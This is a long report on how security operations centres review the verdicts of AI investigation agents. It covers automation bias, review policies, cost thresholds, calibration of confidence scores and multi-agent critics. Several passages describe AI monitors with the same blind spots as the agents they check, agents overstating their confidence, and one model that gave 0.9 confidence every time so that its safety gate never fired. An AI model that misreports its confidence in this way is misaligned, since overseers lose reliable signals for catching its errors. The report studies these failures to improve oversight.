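In the trial, one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong. Suppose an agent returns 1,000 benign verdicts with the same error rate, so 50 of them are attacks, and reviewers behave as the analysts in the trial did.

| | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see the verdict | 50 × 0.54 = 27 | 23 | 950 × 0.14 = 133 |
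| Reviewers work without it | 50 × 0.83 ≈ 41 | 9 | 950 × 0.35 ≈ 333 |

Reviewers who don't see the verdict catch about 14 more attacks but raise 200 more false alarms, or roughly 14 for each additional attack. Hiding the verdict is worthwhile only if missing an attack is more than about 14 times as bad as following up a false alarm. This ratio depends heavily on the agent's error rate. If only five of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong, reviewers would raise about 144 more false alarms for each additional attack they caught.

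These figures come from phishing emails, so applying them to other investigations is an extrapolation. The analysts in the trial had the evidence for each email in one folder, whereas a reviewer of a SOC investigation may have to query several logs and ask a system's owner. That could make reviewers rely more on the verdict, and could also make them less accurate without it. Microsoft has since extended the same agent to some identity and cloud alerts, in preview, but the trial has no data on those.

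### Is the reviewer or the display at fault?

Bono argues that reviewing benign verdicts takes time without adding much protection, because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway, and recommends leaving these emails to the agent. The trial's headline result, that analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent, is based on the assumptions that analysts skip the benign verdicts and that the agent makes no mistakes. With the planted error rates and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1.

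The same results support a different conclusion, that review may have been weak because reviewers saw the verdict first. The Control group caught 83% of the attacks, compared with 54% of the same attacks in the Aware group, so analysts were able to do the work. If so, a SOC should change what reviewers see before it decides that reviewing is pointless.

Even the weaker review has some value. In the example of 1,000 verdicts, reviewers who see the verdict catch 27 attacks that would otherwise go through, but they also raise 133 false alarms, about five for each attack. If a missed attack is only four times as bad as a false alarm, as in the trial's scoring, the review does more harm than good and Bono is right. If it is ten times as bad, the review does more good than harm, leaving aside the time spent reading the harmless cases.

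Unlike the Control group, the Aware group saw the agent's verdicts, and it also received the emails in a different order. Its planted attack came somewhere after the fifth position, among 19 harmless emails, and a long run of harmless emails might make reviewers less watchful. The Blind group could have helped to separate the two effects, because it had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts. If it missed about 17% of the planted attacks, as the Control group did, the verdicts caused the Aware group's extra misses, but if it missed about 46%, as the Aware group did, the order caused them.

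Bono does not report that number. The paper uses the Blind group only to split the productivity gain, attributing about 83% to leaving out the emails judged benign and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The verdict still seems the more likely cause, because wrong suggestions strongly affected the radiologists, but the trial has not established this.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Few experiments have tested remedies on security analysts. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), research is "scant" on how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect analysts' decisions to escalate. Most of the evidence so far therefore comes from medicine, and none of the studies here tested a remedy on an agent's complete investigations.

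One remedy is for reviewers to record a provisional verdict before they see the agent's. Their first verdicts would be like the Control group's, but they could then compare them with the agent's. In the example, they would disagree with the agent on about 374 of the 1,000 cases, and 41 of those 374 would be attacks. The extra work is wasted if they then simply defer to the agent. If they instead look for evidence that favours one verdict over the other, they could catch most of the attacks and reject many of the false alarms.

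*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial in medical diagnosis, compared showing clinicians an AI's opinion first with offering it as a second opinion. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

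This suggests that deciding first does not raise average performance. But the AI scored 87% on its own, so clinicians usually gained by following it. A SOC would have reviewers decide first to catch the minority of cases where the agent is wrong, and an average over all cases is weak evidence of how well that works.

An earlier judgement offers only partial protection in any case. Researchers measure how far advice moves people with the weight of advice:

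weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the doctor settles on 30%, the doctor has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people generally moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Moving halfway can be sensible when the two estimates are equally good. A reviewer choosing between malicious and benign has no halfway point except "undetermined", which is one more reason to allow that verdict.

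Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice from the AI. They may no longer have remembered their first answers, so a reviewer who can see a written note of their own first judgement might be less likely to accept wrong advice.

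Reviewers can also rely on AI too little. *ContextBuddy* notes that delaying an AI's recommendation may cause this, particularly among experienced analysts who distrust AI. Its tool instead showed the evidence for and against each type of attack and recommended none. An investigation agent could similarly present its evidence for "backup" and for "misuse" before giving its verdict.

Analysts might not welcome any of these arrangements. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 SOC analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* and found that they wanted each task to be done entirely by people or entirely by automation, and had little interest in splitting tasks between the two.

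### Making the evidence easy to check

People defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI helps with some medical tasks and not others. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The AI marked spots on the images that radiologists could inspect at once. In a trial of difficult diagnoses, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. A physician checking a written diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning.

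Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it is a reason for a SOC to link each claim in a report to the row that supports it. The screenshots in Banstola and colleagues' reports serve the same purpose, but nobody measured whether they helped analysts catch the agent's errors.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy, because a good explanation makes both right and wrong advice more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment outside security, gave people advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 67.8% of the right advice with the first display design and 77.4% with the fourth. They overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice with the first design and 35.4% with the fourth, a change the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. Weighted by how often the advice was right, overall accuracy was about 62% with the first design and 67% with the fourth.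 A SOC that tracked only overall accuracy would call the fourth design an improvement, although it did not help people find errors.

That matters for the one controlled study here that compared explanations of security alerts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, who works for Palo Alto Networks, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge 16 simulated alerts each, four with each of these displays:

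| What participants saw with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar, with reasons available on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two displays was not significant. Participants found the third the most demanding, but it makes them consider a rival explanation, for example by showing them that an alert would matter less if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons without questioning them. The Rajhans study had no group without AI and did not analyse wrong recommendations separately, so the better displays may only have persuaded people to follow correct recommendations more often.

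Pointing to the evidence does not remove the bias either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment in which people judged tutoring, wrong AI suggestions led to more wrong decisions than having no AI, whether participants saw only a label, written reasoning or highlighted passages. When the AI gave only a wrong label, experienced tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time, and members of the public recruited online did so 76% of the time.

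### Warnings, training and signs of uncertainty

General warnings have not worked well. The Aware group in Microsoft's trial knew that about one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, but 46% of its members still missed the planted attack. Such a warning does not show the analyst which verdict to doubt, and treating all 20 with equal suspicion takes a lot of effort to catch one error.

Training did not stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic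 accuracy was 14 points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. The trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

A warning about the particular case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both cues together, the trial cannot show how much the light contributed.

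A SOC could copy this by having other models rate each investigation, but none of these studies tested that in a SOC. It should help most with reasoning errors, which a second model may notice, and much less with a context gap. Three models that read the same logs and outdated change ticket could all approve the investigation in the backup case.

The agent can also report its own uncertainty. When the agent in Banstola and colleagues' study called a ticket uncertain, analysts rejected its recommended action 60% of the time, compared with 33% when it called the ticket malicious and 0% when it called it benign. Analysts seem to have taken "uncertain" as a cue to decide for themselves, though not necessarily to investigate further. Elastic's instruction to write summaries with no hedging removes that cue.

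### Limiting workload

A lighter workload gives reviewers more time to check, but the evidence is mixed on whether this reduces automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts assess half of the images under time pressure. The experts did not abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice any more often under pressure, but they relied on the AI more and made larger errors. Some other experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less.

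This result is hard to apply to a SOC because an estimate of 60% tumour cells can be slightly or badly wrong, whereas a verdict of benign on an attack is simply wrong. Time pressure might therefore lead reviewers to miss more attacks, or to give less thorough reasons for the same verdicts. Microsoft's trial paid all three groups to work quickly, so it cannot show what they would have done with more time. A SOC could test the effect of time pressure by giving the same cases to reviewers with different time limits.

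More experienced experts relied less on the AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, as did the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study. Banstola and colleagues offered their agent only to experienced analysts for this reason. This is a sensible precaution, but the very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

### Making reviewers accountable

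Reviewers might check more carefully if they had to defend their decisions. Sánchez cites a medical ethicist who recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and give a reason beyond the fact that it came from the AI. In a SOC, "the backup catalogue has an entry for 02:10" would be an acceptable reason, but "the agent found it benign" would not. Rajhans suggests logging which explanations an analyst opened before approving a verdict. Neither Sánchez nor Rajhans tested whether these measures reduce errors.

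Signing a report is probably not enough to stop reviewers from accepting wrong verdicts. The analysts in the university SOC filed every report under their own names, yet they kept all 38 benign verdicts and seldom asked for the raw evidence.

Accountability can also distort decisions if it applies to only one kind of error. Sánchez points out that a doctor could be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. A SOC reviewer is more likely to be blamed for a missed attack than for an unnecessary escalation, so the reviewer's safest response is to escalate almost everything. The scoring in Microsoft's trial created a similar incentive, which may be one reason why the Control group called 35% of the harmless emails malicious.

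## Deciding which investigations a person must review

Escalating almost everything only means that another analyst has to read it. A SOC with two people on shift has to choose which of the agent's investigations they read, and each way of choosing misses a different kind of error.

### Six policies and the errors that escape them

The last column of the table applies each policy to the invented backup case, which the agent closed as benign with 93% confidence.

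| Policy | Errors that escape | Does a person see the backup case? |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Errors that the reviewers themselves miss | Yes |
| Review only malicious verdicts | Every wrong benign verdict | No |
| Review below a confidence threshold | Confident mistakes, including many context gaps | Not with a threshold of 90% |
| Review by possible harm and reversibility | Attacks that start on unimportant machines, or on important ones that the asset list describes wrongly | Yes, if finance files count as sensitive |
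| Review when required context was not found | Outdated or irrelevant facts that count as "found", and facts nobody thought to require | Only if the rule demands a ticket valid that night or a complete network log |
| Review a random sample | Everything outside the sample | Only by luck |

Reviewing every investigation puts a person in every decision, but people can still miss attacks. In Bono's trial, the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the planted attacks. Reviewing everything also takes a lot of work. Canale simulated a SOC in which a person reviewed every alert, and analysts contained 32 attacks while doing 76 reviews a day. When software acted on the model's verdicts instead, it contained 17 attacks and left people six reviews a day. The software was faster, with a median of 8.9 minutes compared with 28.7, but two of its 16 actions a day targeted harmless activity.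 The simulated company suffered dozens of attacks a day, so a real SOC would need far more reviews for each attack it contained.

Microsoft's phishing agent follows the second policy. According to Bono, the product resolves the emails it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono used the trial to estimate the result for an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails. Analysts confirmed 88% of the correct malicious verdicts, so the agent and analysts together would catch about 70% (0.80 × 0.88). Analysts without the agent caught 79%, a difference that could be due to chance, and they raised many more false alarms. The policy works well as long as the agent rarely misses an attack, but if it started missing more, nobody would be reviewing the emails it wrongly closed.

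A confidence threshold sends people the cases that the agent found difficult, but a case often looks easy when the agent lacks context, because the remaining evidence is consistent. Canale let Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score, which ordinary code calculated from the detection signals, was below 0.9. These limits reduced the number of detected attacks missing from the analysts' queue from 17 of 39 to 11.

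Choosing investigations for review by possible harm assigns people to the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those involving payment systems, administrator accounts or any response that is hard to undo. An analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop in a minute but can't restore a wiped disk. A wrongly closed case can be corrected only while the logs still exist and somebody has a reason to reopen it. The policy's weakness is that intruders seldom start with the payment system. The attack on 3CX began when one employee installed an old trading program, and an alert about that might well have been ranked as minor.

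A SOC can also list the facts the agent must find for each type of alert, and send the case to a person whenever one is missing. A crude version of this rule would send a person every alert the agent dismissed without finding any records. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, their five original agent designs dismissed 1,148 alerts this way, and 211 of them (18.4%) belonged to the attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of all the alerts in the test, so a dismissal after empty searches was almost no evidence that the alert was harmless. Reviewing these cases would have given people a chance to catch 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals. In the other 391, the agent had found some records.

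This policy depends on what happens to a case with too little evidence. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system that escalates an alert if any of its specialised checks does. That is cautious, but the system labels alerts with insufficient evidence "undetermined" and counts them as non-actionable. A SOC that closes all non-actionable alerts would therefore close a case for lack of evidence when it should send it to a person.

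A random sample catches few errors directly, since a SOC that rereads 2% of its closures will see about 2% of its missed attacks. It is still worth adding to any other policy, because only a random sample regularly includes confident, low-harm closures that don't seem to be missing any context. The sample needs to be larger if the SOC wants to detect a smaller error rate.

### When a review pays for itself

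Suppose the probability that a benign verdict is wrong is *p*. A review costs *C*, reviewers catch a share *r* of the wrong verdicts they see, and each attack they catch saves a loss of *L*. The expected saving is *p* × *r* × *L*, so a review pays for itself when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose a review costs $20, for 20 minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour, and a missed attack costs $50,000. In Microsoft's trial, *r* was 0.54 for analysts who saw the verdict. At that rate, the threshold is 20 / 27,000, so the SOC should review a group of benign verdicts if more than about one in 1,350 (0.07%) is wrong. For analysts who worked without seeing the verdict, *r* was 0.83, which lowers the threshold to about one in 2,075 (0.05%).

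The possible loss changes the threshold far more than the quality of the reviewers does:

| Loss from a missed attack | Threshold with *r* = 0.54 | Threshold with *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (a spare test machine) | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| $50,000 | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| $5 million (the payment system) | 0.0007% | 0.0005% |

This is the argument for choosing which investigations to review based on possible harm. *L* should include only the loss that the review would prevent. If another alert would expose the intruder an hour later, *L* is the damage the intruder does in that hour.

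The calculation also depends on how often benign verdicts are wrong, which varies with the agent and with how common attacks are. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an investigation agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks (2.9%) and cleared 73% of 319 harmless alerts. If 1% of a SOC's alerts were attacks, about 0.04% of that agent's benign verdicts would be wrong, just under both $50,000 thresholds. If 2% were attacks, about 0.08% would be wrong, and reviewing every closure would be worth the cost.

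An average can hide large differences between types of alert. The same agent missed 0.7% of brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries one password after another, and 6.0% of the attacks in cases about misconfigured systems. If 1% of alerts were attacks, about 0.01% of its brute-force closures and about 0.07% of its misconfiguration closures would be wrong. A SOC could sensibly have people review the misconfiguration closures but not the brute-force ones.

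Where attacks are very rare, reviewing average closures is hard to justify. Ndichu and colleagues cite a rate of one attack in 10,000 alerts. At that rate, a missed attack would have to cost more than $9 million to justify the expense of reviewing this agent's typical closure. Reviewers would have to concentrate on cases that are riskier than average for some known reason.

The formula leaves out the reviewers' false alarms. If reviewers wrongly escalate a share *f* of the harmless cases, and each false alarm costs *F* to follow up, the threshold rises to about (*C* + *fF*) / (*rL*). In Microsoft's trial, *f* was 14% for analysts who saw the benign verdict and 35% for those who didn't. With *F* at $100, the threshold is about 0.13% for both groups. The analysts who didn't see the verdict lose their advantage because they raise more false alarms.

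### What a confidence score would have to mean

To apply the rule to a single case, a SOC needs a reliable probability. A score is calibrated if, for example, verdicts given 93% confidence are right 93% of the time. If the agent's score in the backup case were calibrated, the verdict would have a 7% chance of being wrong, which is nearly 100 times the 0.07% threshold, and a $20 review would save $1,890 on average.

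By the same reasoning, the SOC would have to review every benign verdict with confidence below about 99.93%. With the common cut-off of 90%, it would accept up to one wrong closure in ten. People who use that cut-off are presumably treating the score as a ranking of cases, which can't show where to stop reviewing.

To check calibration, a SOC collects past verdicts that somebody has checked without relying on the agent. It groups them by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its verdicts that were right. A plot of this comparison is called a reliability diagram. Points on the diagonal indicate calibrated scores, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Testing a claimed error rate as low as 0.07% takes thousands of closures with known answers.

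The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. Canale found that the stated confidence of the two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one of them did no better than a constant 50%. A model can also get a low score without being able to tell attacks from other alerts. If 1% of alerts are attacks, a model that gives every alert a 1% chance scores about 0.01.

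A language model's stated confidence can be unreliable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting an agent for its confidence, and all three gave figures above the actual success rate. The paper attributes this to an agent's incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. The scores still helped to rank cases, but they needed recalibration before anyone could read them as probabilities. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident because the results are noisy. An investigation agent gathers nearly all its evidence by searching, so it may well have the same problem.

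The score can also be copied from the training examples. Canale trained a small model on examples that all had a confidence of 0.9, and it then gave every answer a confidence of 0.9. A rule that let the model close alerts only at 0.9 or above therefore never blocked a closure, and 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's verdict were dropped from the queue. After a second round of the same training, none of the 25 were dropped, but the score was still 0.9 every time, so it could not distinguish the much safer version from the dangerous one.

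Recalibration replaces each stated score with the frequency observed for similar scores in the past. It can correct a model that is regularly overconfident, but it can't separate cases with the same score, and it can go out of date. Canale set a malware classifier's threshold to produce false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files. In two of the next eleven months, the actual rates were 0.35% and 0.62%, even though the classifier still ranked files almost perfectly.

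The risk score calculated by ordinary code proved more useful than the model's confidence. In Canale's complete system, alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more went to analysts without the model seeing them, and a similar rule covered some severe signals. As a result, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 decided the other 25 and missed none, though in three new simulations it missed four of 23.

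A SOC without calibrated scores can still apply the cost rule to groups of alerts. It can use cases that people reinvestigated independently to estimate the share of wrong closures for each alert type, and require a person to review every case of that type if the share is above the threshold. It can also require review of any case that involves its most valuable systems or has missing context.

### A simulated test of a cost-based threshold

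*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* tests a similar rule. It assumes that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and escalates an alert when the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack) = 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

The test used two standard statistical classifiers, logistic regression and random forest, on recorded network connections from a public dataset. It compared three rules by adding the number of false alarms to ten times the number of missed attacks. The baseline rule escalated at a raw score of 0.5. The "misaligned" rule escalated at a raw score of 0.7, to imitate analysts who act only when the confidence looks high. The "aligned" rule used recalibrated scores and the 9% threshold.

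| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline (0.5) | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned (0.7) | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned (0.09) | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline (0.5) | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned (0.7) | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
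| Random forest | Aligned (0.09) | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut the cost by more than 80% for both classifiers, and it still had the lowest cost when the cost ratio varied from 5:1 to 20:1. But it changed both the scores and the threshold, and the paper did not test the 9% threshold on the raw scores, so we can't tell how much recalibration contributed. The lower threshold probably explains much of the reduction. The aligned rule also escalated any alert with a probability between 45% and 55% as a safety measure, but this can't have made any difference because the 9% threshold already escalated all of them.

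Attacks were also far more common in this data than in a SOC. With logistic regression, the aligned rule caught 21,407 more attacks than the baseline and raised 7,437 more false alarms, or about one extra false alarm for every three extra attacks caught. No SOC could expect a ratio that low when 99% of its alerts are harmless.

No analysts took part in the simulation, and each "interface" was a fixed threshold. The paper proposes, as future work, a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with all three displays. The simulation results therefore support lower thresholds where missed attacks do serious harm, but they can't show that analysts would act on a better-designed score.

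### Slack's director, experts and critic

Another way to save reviewers' time is to have a second AI check the investigation first. Slack, which makes workplace chat software, does this in its own security team. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes how Slack's system began in May 2025 as a single prompt of about 300 words. Some results were excellent, but sometimes the model jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success, so the team made the questioning a separate task.

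The system now has three kinds of agent. A director puts a question to all the experts, then follows up with whichever one has something relevant. It also keeps a journal, decides when the investigation is finished and then writes the report. Four experts answer from their own data sources, covering access, cloud systems, code and known threats. A critic checks the experts' findings, gives each finding a credibility score and builds a timeline from the most credible ones. The experts use the cheapest models because they read the most data, the critic uses a stronger one, and the director uses the most expensive.

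The critic can look up the exact query behind a finding, the result it returned and the tools available to the expert. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* gives the example of an alert set off by a developer's software installation. The critic noted in its timeline that one expert had failed to find the program's parent process because it searched with the wrong field name. A reviewer who saw only "parent process not found" might have taken that as a fact about the computer.

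Slack also published the scores for 170,000 findings:

| Score | Label | Criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources support it and none contradicts it | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | The evidence is mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | The evidence is poor | 10.4% |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | There is no evidence, or the expert misread it | 15.4% |

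The critic scored just over a quarter of the findings below "plausible", so it doesn't approve everything. But Slack does not report how often people agreed with the scores, and the table doesn't show whether the critic was right to reject those findings.

In one case, an alert flagged a sequence of commands that turned out to be part of legitimate monitoring. An expert reported that the programs involved handled credentials securely, but the critic saw in the same evidence that a credential was exposed in the command line of an earlier program in the chain. The director redirected the investigation, and Slack's staff referred the problem to the team that owned the service.

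Tsegai and colleagues measured the benefit of separating these roles. In their redesigned agent, one model commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first model's private reasoning, and a third acts as judge and can order more searches. The judge corrected 31 wrong verdicts and reversed no correct ones, whereas the agents that reviewed their own work had done more harm than good. The redesigned agent also sent 18.4% of alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original designs.

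Using several agents takes more tokens and time than using one. In the test by Wei and colleagues, some of whom work for the security company Fluency Security, the multi-agent system used 23,600 tokens and took 152 seconds for a typical alert. A single agent with the same tools used 4,152 tokens and took 45 seconds. The false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2% with the multi-agent system, but the paper gives no separate figure for missed attacks.

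### A critic with the same sources has the same gaps

The critic caught the exposed credential because it was in the records. In the invented backup case, a critic could notice the unfamiliar computer and the gap in the network log, but it could not find out whether an engineer had moved the backup, because no record available to either agent showed this.

Slack acknowledges that the critic may create false assurance, because it is a language model too. The team therefore uses a stronger model for the critic, limits it to judging the findings it receives, and makes it fit them into one coherent timeline, which tends to expose invented details. These measures should reduce invention and misreading, but they are less useful against a context gap, because an innocent explanation can be coherent even when context is missing. In the software installation example, the timeline scored 0.83, although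 the records did not include the login that began the session or the command that started the installation. The explanation was right, but an intruder using the developer's account could have left many of the same records.

Language models also tend to accept reassuring information from other tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. Some notes contained a false assurance that a safety check existed, and others a false alarm that one was missing. The models could have disproved either by reading the code.

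The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven newer models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the check and found it. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

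When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In a test on new code, giving it the results of those checks raised its detection of flawed functions that came with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. Instructions in the original prompt were less reliable. Presenting assurances as claims to verify gained 18 points on the first set of functions, but a statistically insignificant 8 on another.

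Analysts in Microsoft's trial had a similar bias, since the agent's benign verdicts swayed them more than its malicious ones. A second AI may therefore be weakest where the human reviewer is also weak. To correct for this, a SOC could have its critic check every reassuring claim separately, such as "the ticket covers this work" or "no data left the network". But Liu and Gao's experiment used code that always contained the answer. A critic that can't open the backup catalogue can only report that the claim is unconfirmed, and the case should then go to a person.

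### What practitioners let agents do alone

Security staff were already deciding for themselves which investigations a person must review before most of this research appeared. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from three security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that described a use of language models, 139 discussed triage and incident response, more than any other use. Practitioners mostly described the model as an assistant that suggests explanations or connects events while the analyst decides. Others had the model triage alerts first and a person approve the result.

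Only five posts described fully autonomous work. In one, a security chief reported a system that isolates computers, runs scans and disables suspicious accounts without waiting for a person. More cautious teams used AI for analysis but did not let it act. A senior analyst on one such team wrote that a model had cut triage from about 45 minutes to less than two.

Opinions on autonomy were negative in 41 of 47 posts, and opinions on reliability were negative in 55 of 58. Practitioners complained about invented evidence and answers that changed between runs. One said correcting the model took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with the incidents. Those who had adopted language models used them more for writing scripts (28% of posts about active use) and reports (26%) than for triage and response (18%). An analyst can usually test a script before using it, but a benign verdict is much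 harder to test.

Nath and colleagues could not verify the posters' jobs, and they note that Reddit users may be more enthusiastic about new technology than most security staff. The posts are more than a year old, and agents have improved considerably since, so the posts are better evidence of how practitioners decide what to delegate than of how much they delegate today.

One team in the study uses a model to assess frequent, noisy, low-impact alerts, and a person sees only the outliers. Basing the policy on possible harm is probably a sensible place to start. But the model also selects the outliers, so an attack it misclassifies as routine noise never reaches a person. The team would need to review a sample of the remaining alerts to find out how often that happens.

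## Writing a review standard that different reviewers apply alike

Two analysts on that team may read the same sample and disagree about which alerts the model misclassified. A review standard is a set of written rules meant to help different reviewers reach the same result on the same investigation. Okada and colleagues found that most of the organisations whose staff they interviewed had no written criteria for judging a report, although their veteran analysts and managers looked for much the same things. Shared but unwritten criteria may be enough where a few veterans do all the reviewing, but they give a new reviewer nothing to follow.

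### What the standard has to settle

Reviewers will differ unless the standard fixes how much evidence each verdict needs. A SOC could start with these rules:

- **Malicious:** the records show an attack or an attempted one, and at least one finding counts against the most plausible innocent cause.
- **Benign:** the evidence explains the behaviour that raised the alert, and every required organisational fact has a source that was current at the time.
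- **Undetermined:** a required fact or log is missing, or the evidence fits two explanations about equally well.

Under the rule for benign verdicts, reviewers could not have cleared the 3CX app on 22 March, because its valid signature did not explain why a phone app was injecting code into other programs. The standard should also specify whether an attack the firewall blocked counts as malicious, since the university analysts and their agent disagreed about that on four tickets.

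Reviewers have to be required to choose "undetermined" when its conditions apply, or a busy reviewer will mark the case benign instead. They can also misuse it to avoid a difficult decision. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, warns intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A SOC can discourage this by making the reviewer name the missing fact, the person who can supply it and a deadline.

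The required facts depend on the type of alert:

| Alert | Facts to check | Who can confirm them |
|---|---|---|
| A service account reads many files | The job's usual computer and schedule; an approval valid at that hour | The owner of the job |
| Sign-in from a new country | Employment status; travel; whose device it is | The person's manager |
| New service on several servers | A change ticket naming the servers and the time | The engineer who did the work |
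| Antivirus flags approved software | What the flagged behaviour does; whether this version is the approved one | An analyst who can examine the program |

Okada and colleagues point out that a SOC can rarely have complete, current knowledge of every environment it monitors. The list therefore has to allow "not found" and "not checked" as answers, as long as the reviewer doesn't then treat the case as benign.

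The standard also has to name who may accept a benign closure and who may approve a response, as these are often different people. To reduce bias, Okada and colleagues had practitioners score only reports from environments the practitioners were not responsible for. An outsider is less likely to defend a colleague's work but knows less about what is normal in that environment, so a SOC that copies this should let the reviewer ask an insider questions.

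Reviews need a time limit and a rule for what happens when time runs out. At the researchers' company, a manager takes more than 30 minutes on average to give feedback on one report, which is manageable because each environment produces only one or two such reports a day. At 100 reports a day, feedback would take more than 50 hours. A SOC could allow five minutes for a routine alert and thirty for one that involves the payment system. A reviewer who runs out of time before finishing the required checks should record the result as "undetermined".

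### Wording uncertainty

ICD 203 is most useful to a SOC for its rules on uncertainty. Congress demanded standards of this kind in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which National Intelligence University lists among the estimates that used confidence terms without explaining them. ICD 203 ties each term to a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
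| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is how probable the event is, while confidence is how good the basis for the judgement is. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A reviewer would write "This was likely a backup. Our confidence in that is low, because the owner has not replied" instead of "We have moderate confidence that this was likely a backup". Analysts must also state any assumption the argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

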